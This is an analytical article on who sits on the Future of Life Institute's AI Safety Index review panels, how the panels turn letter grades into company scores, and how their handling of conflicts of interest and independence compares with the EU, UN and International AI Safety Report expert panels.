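# Who grades AI developers on safety: the composition and independence of scorecard review panels

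## What does a safety scorecard's review panel decide?

A safety scorecard is a published comparison in which an organisation gives AI companies grades or scores for their safety practices. These range from testing new models for dangerous abilities to protecting employees who report problems. Companies disclose a fair amount about these practices, but the information is spread across technical documents, policy pages and interviews that few people read side by side. A scorecard reduces it to a letter grade for each company, and much of that grade's authority comes from the people who awarded it.

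The best-known example is the AI Safety Index. Its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, pays for, designs and publishes it. The institute is a US nonprofit that campaigns for particular policies as well as publishing research. Its 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large-scale AI training drew 30,000 signatories, according to TIME. In the two-page summary of the July 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the institute argued that competition can push companies to put profit before safety, and said it convenes a panel of experts to improve those incentives. The first edition, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), came out in December 2024 with seven experts and six companies. Later editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

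The latest of these, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the US, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China, and Mistral from France. Seven reviewers graded them using evidence on 37 indicators, each covering one company practice, such as bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws in a model). The indicators are grouped into six domains, and each company receives one grade per domain.

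| Domain | What the evidence covers | Indicators | Entries for nine companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders | 6 | 54 |
| Current Harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | 9 | 81 |
| Safety Frameworks | Published plans for identifying and limiting severe risks | 4 | 36 |
| Existential Safety | Preparation for AI that could cause human extinction or escape human control for good | 4 | 36 |
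| Governance & Accountability | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | 4 | 36 |
| Information Sharing | Openness about models and risks, stance on regulation | 10 | 90 |

The reviewers chose the grades, but the institute made many decisions before the grading and a few more afterwards. AFP reported, in a story that NDTV ran as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, that seven researchers and governance experts determined the rankings. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

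### What the institute settles before grading starts

The institute chooses the indicators. For the July 2026 edition, it kept all 35 from the previous one and added two under Current Harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents involving their products and one on military use. It took the four Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' published risk plans. Some of the choices are open to dispute, including an indicator for endorsing the institute's own public statement on superintelligence.

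The institute also chooses which companies to grade. It started with the April 11, 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It then considered whether each company was still investing in advanced systems, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on the selection date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. The institute had made the same exception for Meta in December 2025.

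The institute's staff then collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, including companies' technical documents, research papers, policies, interviews, benchmark results and press reports. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on April 20, and five of the nine answered it. Answering is itself one of the Information Sharing indicators, so a company that ignores the survey loses out on that indicator as well as on whatever its answers might have shown. SaferAI supplied its evidence on safety frameworks, the AI Whistleblower Initiative helped to assess whistleblowing policies, and an existing tracker, AI Lab Watch, provided a list of companies' safety research. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

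All of this goes into the grading sheets, the compiled evidence that reviewers work from. In the July 2026 report the sheets take up about 85 pages. For each indicator, the institute wrote a definition, a short argument for why the practice matters and a note on relevant laws, followed by a table with a column for each company. Under biological and chemical risk, the Anthropic entry condenses eleven pages of the technical document for the company's Claude Opus 4.7 model into a few short lists of what the company concluded, why, and which tests it ran. The DeepSeek entry reads "Not Mentioned". Reviewers see the institute's summaries, with links to many of the originals. The sheets also contain the grading scales, which the institute set in absolute terms so that a company cannot earn a good grade just by beating its rivals.

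### What the reviewers decide

Each reviewer receives the full set of sheets but grades only the domains that match their expertise. In each of those domains, the reviewer gives every company a single letter grade and can add a justification and recommendations. Reviewers do not grade individual indicators, and the institute does not set how much each indicator counts.

Panelists have the most discretion in deciding how much weight to give each piece of evidence. A reviewer who thinks independent audits matter most can mark a company down heavily for lacking one, while another reviewer looking at the same evidence rewards the company for the range of its tests. The July 2026 comments on Risk Assessment show a similar difference. Two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the broadest set of risks, and another credited Anthropic with strong tests for autonomous research ability and for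 scheming (a model's pursuit of hidden goals). Reviewers have even more discretion when evidence is thin. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments" and that discretion over weights is in tension with consistency.

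The workload is considerable. The December 2025 sheets covered 35 indicators for eight companies, or 280 entries, and the July 2026 sheets covered 37 indicators for nine companies, or 333 entries. For the earlier edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers received the sheets on November 10, 2025, and grading closed on November 20. A reviewer who graded all six domains would have had to get through 28 entries a day, though most presumably graded fewer because the work was divided by expertise. For 2026, the institute gives a start date of June 3 but no closing date. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the results on July 7, so grading and writing up together took less than five weeks.

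### From letters to a published grade

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale. Its reports give A+ as 4.3, A as 4.0, A- as 3.7, B+ as 3.3 and F as 0, and omit the grades in between. By the usual convention, those are B at 3.0, B- at 2.7, C+ at 2.3, C at 2.0, C- at 1.7, D+ at 1.3, D at 1.0 and D- at 0.7. The index's web page, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), lists only whole letters, but the published results fit the finer scale.

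A company's domain score is the mean of the reviewers' grades in that domain, and its overall score is the mean of its six domain scores. Anthropic's domain scores in December 2025 were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which average to 2.67. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score however many indicators it contains. Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, so on average an indicator in Existential Safety has two and a half times as much weight. This weighting follows from how the institute drew up the domains, and by the institute's account the reviewers had no say in it.

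The way averages are turned back into letters can change a company's grade. Each number on the scale appears to be the minimum for its letter, with no rounding up. Anthropic's 2.66 in July 2026 earned a C+ because B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C between the two editions because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. (One passage of the 2026 report still gives it a C+, apparently by mistake, since the tables have a C.) Suppose that three reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade by a single step, usually 0.3. The domain score would rise by 0.1 and the overall score by less than 0.02. Two changes of that size would have kept OpenAI at C+, and one could have reversed the order of Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and Z.ai (0.88). Closing Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI would take more than twenty.

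The number of reviewers who grade each domain therefore matters, but the institute does not publish it. In December 2025 it said that a domain score counted only if at least three panelists had submitted an assessment. The corresponding sentence in the July 2026 report omits that condition. The institute may have dropped the rule or may only have stopped mentioning it.

The December 2025 scores suggest that three reviewers graded Current Harms and six graded Existential Safety. All eight Current Harms scores are possible averages of three grades. Anthropic's 2.43, for example, is 7.3 divided by 3, and OpenAI's 1.77 is 5.3 divided by 3. The Existential Safety scores fit six graders but not three. This inference assumes that the same people graded every company in a domain, and six or seven graders could also have produced the Current Harms scores by coincidence. If the inference is right,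 each reviewer accounted for a third of every company's grade in Current Harms and a sixth in Existential Safety. Outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for July 2026 because the institute published only letter grades for the domains.

The institute names the reviewers but keeps their individual grades, and the spread between them, confidential. Its description of the method does not list who graded which domain. Two reviewers, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have signed comments on the index's web page, which give their general views but not their grades. Confidentiality probably makes the reviewers somewhat more candid, since an academic whose students may want jobs at these companies can be blunter in private. But outsiders cannot match grades to reviewers, so they cannot check directly whether a reviewer with some connection to a company graded it more kindly than the others did.

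The institute then publishes the results with a selection of the reviewers' comments. One reviewer's comment can later be presented as the view of several. In the detailed findings for July 2026, one reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The executive summary attributes the same words to "reviewers" and applies them to four companies, and the Axios story attributes the criticism to the panel. Another comment, also from one reviewer, called Anthropic's plan for mitigating existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". In the summary, panelists judge the attempts of several companies "entirely inadequate", and AFP applied the phrase to efforts across the industry. Other reviewers may well have agreed in comments that the institute did not quote, but a reader of the summary or the press coverage cannot tell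 one expert's opinion from a consensus of seven.

### Independent of whom?

The institute has described the panel as independent in every edition. "Independent" has two meanings here, and a third is often confused with them.

Independence from companies means that a reviewer has no ties to the companies under review. The Future of Life Institute already applies a very similar test to the outside evaluators that many AI companies bring in to examine a model before release. In 2026 it revised two survey questions to ask whether those evaluators had financial ties to the company, governance ties or a material commercial dependency on it. It treats payment by OpenAI and Google DeepMind as limiting the independence of their outside testers. It makes sense to ask the same about a reviewer, namely whether one of the nine companies pays her, whether she sits on one of its boards and whether her laboratory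 depends on its money.

Independence from the sponsor means that a reviewer has no ties to the Future of Life Institute and is not under its control. A reviewer can be independent of AI companies but not of the institute, or the reverse. For example, a professor who has never taken money from an AI company might run her laboratory on a grant from the institute, while an engineer with shares in OpenAI might have no connection with the institute. Even a reviewer with neither kind of tie works from indicators and evidence that the institute selected, so she is not fully independent of it.

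Perceived neutrality is how impartial the panel looks to companies, journalists, officials and the public, whether or not it is impartial. A panel can look neutral because nobody knows about its members' many ties, or look partisan because its members have spoken out about the dangers of AI, even if they have no ties. Some complaints are about the institute's design of the scorecard rather than the panel. When AFP asked Mistral about its last place, the company replied that the report's framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral could have made that objection whoever the seven reviewers were.

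Grants, contracts and job histories can show whether a reviewer has ties. What people say about the panel and whether they use its grades show whether they see it as neutral. Neither kind of evidence proves bias, because reviewers can grade fairly or unfairly whether or not they have ties.

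## Who has sat on the AI Safety Index panels?

Eleven people have graded companies for the AI Safety Index since it began in December 2024, and four of them have served on every panel. The table below draws on the short biographies of each reviewer that the Future of Life Institute prints in every edition. For July 2025, the biographies are in the edition's two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), lists the same six people.

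| Reviewer | Position | Group | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Assistant professor, University of Montreal; founder of Evitable | Technical academic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tegan Maharaj | Assistant professor, HEC Montréal | Technical academic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sneha Revanur | Founder and president, Encode | Head of an advocacy organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
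| Stuart Russell | Professor, UC Berkeley | Technical academic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jessica Newman | Director, AI Security Initiative, UC Berkeley | Governance academic | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | Technical academic | Yes | – | – | – |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Governance academic | Yes | – | – | – |
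| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistant professor, MIT | Technical academic | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sharon Li | Associate professor, University of Wisconsin-Madison | Technical academic | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Yi Zeng | Professor, Renmin University of China (in 2025, Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Technical academic | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Robert Trager | Director, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Governance academic | – | – | – | Yes |

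Technical academics have held most of the seats on every panel. The term here means university researchers who mainly study how AI systems work and how to make them safe, while governance academics mainly study the rules and institutions around those systems.

| Group | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical academics | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Governance academics | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
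| Heads of advocacy organisations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Some of these people fit two groups. Krueger is a professor, but his 2026 biography also lists him as the founder of Evitable, and in July 2025 the institute described his work as a mix of technical research and "education, outreach, governance and advocacy". Moving him to the advocacy group would change the July 2026 count to four technical academics, one governance academic and two advocates. Zeng is an AI professor, but he is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and serves on UN and UNESCO advisory bodies, so he could count as a governance academic. Maharaj works on machine learning in a department of decision sciences and runs a laboratory on ecological risk and responsible AI. Kasirzadeh's biography does not name her field, but she belongs with the governance academics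 because she previously directed research at the University of Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures.

Revanur is the only reviewer in any edition whose main job is outside a university. She founded Encode, a youth-led organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

### Who stayed and who left

Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell have sat on the panels for all four editions, filling 16 of the 28 seats. In July 2025 they made up two thirds of the panel.

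Bengio and Kasirzadeh left after the first edition and Hadfield-Menell joined, reducing the panel from seven members to six. Neither the July 2025 summary nor the press release mentions the departures. Li and Zeng joined in December 2025, and nobody else had left by then. By July 2026, Newman and Hadfield-Menell had left and Trager had joined.

The Future of Life Institute called the July 2026 panel "largely unchanged from the previous edition" and thanked Trager for joining, but did not mention that two of the previous eight reviewers had left. The description is defensible, since six of the seven reviewers had served before, but a reader would have to compare two reports to find out that anyone had left. The institute gave no reason for any of the four departures. Reviewers are volunteers with a heavy workload, and people leave such roles for many ordinary reasons. Nothing in the index's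 documents suggests a dispute.

Reviewer turnover matters because the institute invites readers to compare editions. It prints a grade trend for each company and keeps its indicators largely stable so that changes in the scores reflect changes in company practice, but a change of reviewers can also move the scores. Suppose six people grade a domain, and four give a company a D+ (1.3) while two give it a C (2.0), for a domain score of 1.53. If the two who gave a C leave and a newcomer gives a D (1.0), the score falls to 1.24, although the company has done nothing different. The overall score would fall by about 0.05, which is more than OpenAI's score fell when it lost its C+ in July 2026. A drop as large as xAI's, from 1.17 to 0.65, is much harder to explain this way.

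Outsiders cannot tell how much of any change in scores came from the change in reviewers because the individual grades are confidential. The institute could show this by recomputing both editions' scores from the grades of the six reviewers who served on both panels and publishing the results next to the official scores.

### Where the reviewers work

Until December 2025, every academic on the panel worked in the US or Canada. (The biographies give no country for Revanur and describe Encode as a global organisation.) Five of the seven members of the first panel were at two institutions. Bengio, Krueger and Maharaj belonged to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, and Newman and Russell worked at Berkeley. Krueger also listed an affiliation with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell directs, in every edition up to December 2025.

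The index averages its reviewers' grades, which works best when reviewers make their mistakes independently. If several share an assumption because they belong to the same professional circles, averaging does not remove it. These five work on different problems, though, and colleagues can disagree. The panel has since become less concentrated. In July 2026, three of the seven reviewers came from Mila or Berkeley, and the others included one in Oxford and one in Beijing.

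Zeng is the only reviewer who works in China, which is home to three of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition. When Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek both failed in July 2025, Hardin acknowledged that the index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. A reviewer who knows China's rules can tell whether a company is acting voluntarily or following the law. Zeng knows them well, as his December 2025 biography listed a seat on China's national committee for the governance of new-generation AI.

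Z.ai and DeepSeek both rose to a D in December 2025, when Zeng first served. The rise is not clearly due to him, because the Future of Life Institute also changed several indicators in that edition and added a summary of Chinese regulation to each domain of the grading sheets. The institute has not made public which domains he graded. By July 2026, with Zeng still on the panel, Z.ai had slipped to a D- and DeepSeek had failed again. The institute has kept the regulatory summary, partly for panelists "who may be less acquainted with recent legislative developments in China".

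No biography places a reviewer in the European Union. The gap became more noticeable in July 2026, when the index first graded an EU company, Mistral. The grading sheets include the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among their reference points. Newman had taken part in plenary meetings on that code, according to her December 2025 biography, but she was no longer on the panel. None of the seven remaining biographies lists a role in it.

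### Technical judgement and knowledge of policy

The technical academics contribute most when evidence is hard to judge. A grading sheet can list a company's published research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but judging whether that research would prevent a disaster takes a specialist. In July 2026 one reviewer argued that it would not, because "detection is not prevention" and because a focus on a model's internals leaves out the setting in which people use it. A reviewer also dismissed chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, as an untrustworthy method that companies promote as showing the model's real reasoning. Other specialists would dispute both judgements, but a panel without technical members could hardly have made them.

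Those members do different kinds of work. Li studies the algorithms and theory behind reliable AI, while Hadfield-Menell works on systems with several agents and on how society can oversee machine learning. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Some of the panel's comments reflect this variety. In December 2025, for instance, one reviewer pointed out that no company assesses the climate or environmental risks of its systems, which a panel of only specialists in controlling advanced AI might not have raised.

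Governance specialists are better placed to judge whether a company's rules would hold up under pressure. Several criticisms in the July 2026 edition are of this kind, including that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on risk, and that xAI has no defined decision-maker who must approve a risky release. Newman brought experience of how governments and standards bodies write such rules. Besides the EU code, she worked with the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, also lists her as a contributor. Trager studies international governance, diplomacy and the design of institutions, which is more relevant to relations between states than to the inner workings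 of a company.

Revanur's contribution overlaps with theirs. Revanur runs a campaign for AI regulation and can be expected to know which companies supported or fought particular bills, which one of the Information Sharing indicators covers. That knowledge does not settle whether a campaigner should grade companies on their positions on those bills.

The panel has too few governance specialists to grade the governance domain alone. The December 2025 panel had one governance academic and one head of an advocacy organisation, one short of the three-grader minimum. Anthropic scored 2.82 for Governance & Accountability, and no three grades on the index's scale average to that. At least four people must therefore have graded the domain, and at least two of them must have been technical academics, though one could have been Zeng. The July 2026 panel had the same balance. A computer scientist can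 read a whistleblowing policy, but most panellists earned their seats through other expertise.

Some fields are missing altogether. The institute introduces none of the eleven as a lawyer, biologist, chemist or clinician, yet the indicators call on all of those skills:

- Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns a company's legal structure.
- The Risk Assessment sheets summarise tests of whether a model could help someone to make a biological or chemical weapon.
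- The new indicator on safety incidents covers lawsuits over suicides that families blame on chatbots.

Military expertise is also limited. In July 2026 the grading sheets covered military use at all nine companies, but according to the institute, reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic. The evidence on Anthropic may have been the most striking, but a panel with a specialist in the law of war might still have compared the companies more evenly. The institute accepts that the panel "cannot encompass all relevant domains", and it uses outside help to fill some of the gaps when it compiles the evidence. This improves the material reviewers read but does not give them the background to weigh it.

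### Former lab staff

No panelist's biography in any of the four editions lists a staff job or internship at a company that develops frontier AI models. Kasirzadeh comes closest. Her biography in the Future of Life Institute's first edition lists her as a former visiting faculty researcher at Google, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind was among the companies she helped grade.

A visit is a weaker connection to a company than a job. Visiting academics usually keep their university posts and spend a limited time at the company, often on a single project. Employees depend on the company for their income and may own shares in it, but they also see how it makes decisions. Internships, which are common among doctoral students in machine learning, last a few months and fall in between. Kasirzadeh's biography does not include the dates of her visit or the team she worked with, so it is unclear how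 much she saw of Google's safety work. She served on only one panel.

The biographies are weak evidence that nobody else has worked for these companies. They are a few sentences long, and eight of the eleven reviewers' biographies list no past employer. Li's, for example, covers her research, her awards and her role at a major conference, but no job before her present one. Even important posts can be left out. Krueger was a founding research director of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which dates from 2023, but the index did not mention this until July 2026. The documented number of former staff is zero, but machine learning researchers often move between universities and company laboratories, so full CVs could well show past jobs or internships, most likely among the technical academics.

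The index lacks the inside knowledge that former staff have. The institute admits that it struggles to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little, and that hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture may get too little credit. Reviewers can read that OpenAI's leadership is able to override its safety advisers, but a former employee might know whether it ever does. A former Google DeepMind employee might know which body there, if any, could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives, which was unclear in the July 2026 edition. Krueger's time at the UK institute, which tests companies' models, may have given him some of this knowledge, but a government tester still sees a company from outside.

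One argument against putting former staff on the panel is that most have inside knowledge of only one of the nine companies. That knowledge also dates quickly. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, so someone who left in 2024 would remember different rules. Some could not speak freely. The index criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising the company. Others may still hold shares, feel loyal to old colleagues or have left on bad terms. The institute chose academics over people from industry for its first panel to reduce conflicts of interest like these.

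A former employee of a graded company would cause a problem for the method even if she were fair. Reviewers are supposed to grade from the same sheets. If she marks the company down because of something she saw there, the other reviewers cannot weigh it and the company cannot answer it. Asking her not to grade her old employer would help, but it would cause another problem on a panel this small. In a domain with three graders, that company would be left with two, and its grade would no longer be comparable with the others. If she were the strictest of the three, her absence would raise only her old employer's average.

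Former staff would probably be more useful before the grading starts. They could help the institute write its company survey, since they know which questions a company would find hard to answer vaguely. For example, OpenAI disclosed in one survey answer that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A former employee would know to ask how long that period was, how many people had access and who approved it. The company's reply would then go into the grading sheets for every reviewer to use.

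## How are reviewers chosen, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

The Future of Life Institute picks every reviewer for the AI Safety Index itself and has published only a few sentences about how it chooses them. It wrote that the experts on the first panel, in December 2024, had "volunteered" and that selection "focused on academia rather than industry to reduce potential conflicts of interest". In December 2025, it said it had chosen its eight reviewers for "domain expertise and absence of conflicts of interest", and it used the same phrase about the seven reviewers of July 2026.

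The newer claim, that the whole panel has no conflicts, is stronger. Preferring academics makes conflicts less likely, but a professor can still own shares in an AI company, consult for one or run a laboratory on its grants. To claim that no reviewer has a conflict, the institute must have asked them about such ties or looked them up, and must have had some idea of which ties would rule a person out. In its account of the method, the institute does not define a conflict, list the questions it put to reviewers or publish any declarations in either report. It also does not explain who suggested the candidates, or what happens if a reviewer takes a job or a grant between editions. It assigns domains to reviewers by expertise, but does not mention any reviewer being recused from grading a particular company.

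It is also unclear whether the reviewers were paid. "Volunteered" suggests that the first panel was unpaid, though it could just mean that the reviewers agreed to take part. The methodology sections of the two later reports do not mention pay.

Readers cannot tell whether the claim covers ties to the institute as well as ties to the graded companies. The institute may well run checks it does not describe, since a few emails would be enough for seven or eight reviewers. The lack of a published rule is not evidence that anyone has a conflict.

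### Kinds of conflict

The European Commission had to settle the same question for a much larger group, the 60-expert scientific panel that helps it enforce the EU's AI Act. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) defines a conflict as any situation in which someone has an interest that "may compromise or be reasonably perceived to compromise" their ability to act independently and in the public interest. An interest can therefore count even if it never affects their judgment. Applicants declare their interests on a form with eight headings, which cover most of the ties that could matter for scorecard reviewers.

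Employment is the simplest conflict of interest, since a reviewer who gives her own employer a low grade may hurt her career. The Commission asks about all work in the past five years, including consultancy and unpaid posts.

Shares count as a conflict of interest only above €10,000 in one company or 5% of its votes, which exempts people with trivial holdings. A scorecard reviewer who owns shares in Meta has a reason to grade Meta generously, and also to grade its rivals harshly, because readers compare the companies.

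Research funding is harder to define. The Commission asks about support for the applicant and for "the research entity to which you belong", including fellowships and help in kind. On a broad reading, a professor would have to declare a company's gift to her department even if she received none of the money, and many computer scientists would have something to declare. The question also covers money from nonprofits with an interest in the field, so an applicant with a grant from the Future of Life Institute would presumably have to declare it. The Commission's form therefore partly covers independence from a sponsor as well as from companies.

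Advisory posts often pay little, but they can still create a conflict of interest, because an adviser may have helped write the policy she is now grading. The Commission asks whether applicants have taken part in an organisation's internal decisions or had a vote on a scientific advisory body.

Litigation can bias a reviewer against a company as easily as in its favour. The Commission's form covers legal representation and expert testimony in court. Either could easily matter for the index, because its grading sheets now cover lawsuits over suicides. A reviewer who had been an expert witness in one of those cases would be grading the company partly on a dispute in which she had taken a side.

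An intellectual conflict of interest comes from a reviewer's views rather than from money. The Commission asks applicants whether they have held any position, paid or unpaid, in which they "represented interests or defended an opinion" in the field. The head of a campaigning organisation would have to answer yes. A professor who had signed an open letter or written a newspaper column would probably answer no, though she could mention it under the form's last heading, which covers anything else that might seem to undermine her independence. But a signature can be just as relevant. The index has an indicator for endorsing the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a reviewer who had signed it would be grading companies partly on whether they agreed with her.

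The Commission tells applicants that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict. Its staff read the form and decide whether the interest is a conflict. This is sensible, because reviewers tend to judge themselves impartial.

### The EU's scientific panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the EU panel and requires the European Commission to advertise the posts. Anyone who met the published criteria could apply by September 14, 2025, with a CV, a short statement of motivation and a declaration of interests. Applicants who answered "yes" to a question on the declaration without giving details would be rejected. Staff also checked applicants against public information, such as their publications, particularly for conflicts of interest.

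The call bars experts from working for, or having a contract with, any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. This ban applies without exception from the time they apply until their term ends. In the regulation, the Commission added the words "which could affect their independence", which leaves some room for harmless contracts. Jobs that ended before they applied do not disqualify them, but they have to declare those from the past five years.

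For other interests, the Commission can refuse to appoint the applicant or appoint her with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings, taking no part in drafting an opinion or abstaining from a vote. It reconsiders conflicts each time it assigns a task, so a member can be suitable for one task and unsuitable for another. Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change. The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules and replace them from a reserve list of qualified applicants.

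The Commission then publishes each member's name, CV and declaration. It pays members who lead or contribute to tasks the AI Office requests, and covers their travel. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on June 1, nearly a year after the call.

The EU panel and the index's panel are both chosen by the body that receives their work. The Commission enforces the AI Act and appoints the experts who advise it on enforcement. Its procedure allows outsiders to read what a member has declared and argue that the Commission got the decision wrong, but it does not make the members independent of the Commission.

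The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, contended in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that the Commission could never manage the panel's conflicts of interest, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It warned that companies would successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argues that industry ties are acceptable if enough members have none and the group as a whole is impartial, because the best people in the field often have research grants from companies or contracts to test their models.

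The disagreement is over whether each member must be independent or only the group as a whole. Judging the group as a whole is plausible for 60 people, since no single member with a research grant can decide much. The case for it is much weaker for the AI Safety Index, where as few as three people may grade a domain. A panel that small needs either stricter rules for each member or substitute reviewers. The institute could copy the reserve list, for example by asking one or two extra experts to grade only when a regular reviewer has to step aside.

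### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 with its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), and it appoints the panel's 40 members. According to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*, members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest, and the appointments balance gender and geography.

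Disclosing an interest does not exclude someone from the UN panel. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people who work at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, as well as the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who now directs a Chinese research laboratory. The EU's rule would have excluded the employees of the first four companies. But the EU panel helps to enforce a law against particular companies, while the UN panel is a scientific body meant to represent the whole world and does not grade anyone. The AI Safety Index is closer to the EU panel because it grades companies, and a Meta employee who might be a valuable member of a scientific panel should not be grading Meta.

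Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia. Most discussion of scorecards concerns ties to companies, but governments also have interests, especially in an index that compares American and Chinese companies and covers their military work.

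The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel to guide him. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the panel represents 30 countries, including nations invited to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as well as the EU, the OECD and the UN. The government's summary of the principles and procedures lists openness, transparency, diverse expertise and evidence-based judgements, but does not mention declarations of interest. The procedures focus on disagreement among experts. Contributors should seek consensus, and the report should explain where and why experts differ. If contributors cannot reach consensus, the text can include a dissenting view.

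| | AI Safety Index | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The institute | The Commission, after an open call | The General Assembly | Governments nominate advisers; the UK commissioned the chair |
| Ties to AI companies | "Absence of conflicts of interest", with no definition | No job or contract with a provider | Company staff can serve | No rule in the UK's summary |
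| Interests declared | None published | Jobs, funding, shares, positions and family interests, all published | Members disclose conflicts | Not mentioned in the UK's summary |
| What members must balance | Expertise and geography | Expertise, nationality and gender | Gender and geography | Countries and expertise |
| How disagreement appears | Average grades and selected comments | Opinions and recommendations, published with some exceptions | – | Dissenting views can appear in the text |

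Bengio has worked under all four arrangements. He sat on the first AI Safety Index panel, co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the European Commission lists him among its 60 experts. To join the EU panel, he had to declare five years of jobs, funding and advisory posts on a form that is now public. When he graded companies for the index, the institute published a two-sentence biography covering his university posts and his Turing Award. He may have had nothing more to declare in 2024, but the biography wouldn't show whether he did.

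### Balance of opinion

None of these bodies lists a balance of opinion among its criteria for choosing members. The EU's nationality rules require between one and three members from each country, if suitable people apply, and at least four-fifths of the panel from the EU and its close partners. Sixty experts could meet these rules and still all hold the same view of how dangerous AI is.

The US National Academies, which convene expert committees to advise the American government, distinguish conflicts of interest from strong opinions. Their 2003 policy defines a conflict as a financial or similar interest that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. A conflict normally disqualifies a person unless the Academies decide that it is unavoidable and disclose it. They treat strong opinions as a source of bias, which they handle mainly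 by appointing people with different opinions to the same committee. They exclude someone for bias only if she is so committed to a position that she will not consider evidence against it. Candidates disclose their interests to the Academies in confidence, and the public can comment on proposed members before the list is final.

The National Academies' distinction would suit a scorecard well. A reviewer who has campaigned for AI regulation could serve, but the sponsor would also need someone who is sceptical of it. The institute says its panel brings together specialists in technical AI safety, governance and policy, and it does not mention their opinions. It could argue that graders have to agree that the practices matter, because someone who thinks human extinction is a fantasy would have little useful to say about a company's plan for preventing it. That argument is reasonable for Existential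 Safety but much less convincing for domains such as Current Harms, where a sceptic about extinction could judge privacy or watermarking as well as anyone.

### The institute's own test

The Future of Life Institute has written good questions about independence, but they are for the outside organisations that test companies' models. In December 2025, reviewers complained that these testers were not truly independent, and one recommendation to Google DeepMind was to ensure that its evaluators "are not selectively chosen and compensated for".

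In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to be more precise. Question 17 asks whether a company commissioned independent organisations to test its best public model before release, and which ones. Question 18 asks the company to declare each organisation's financial ties, governance ties and material commercial dependency.

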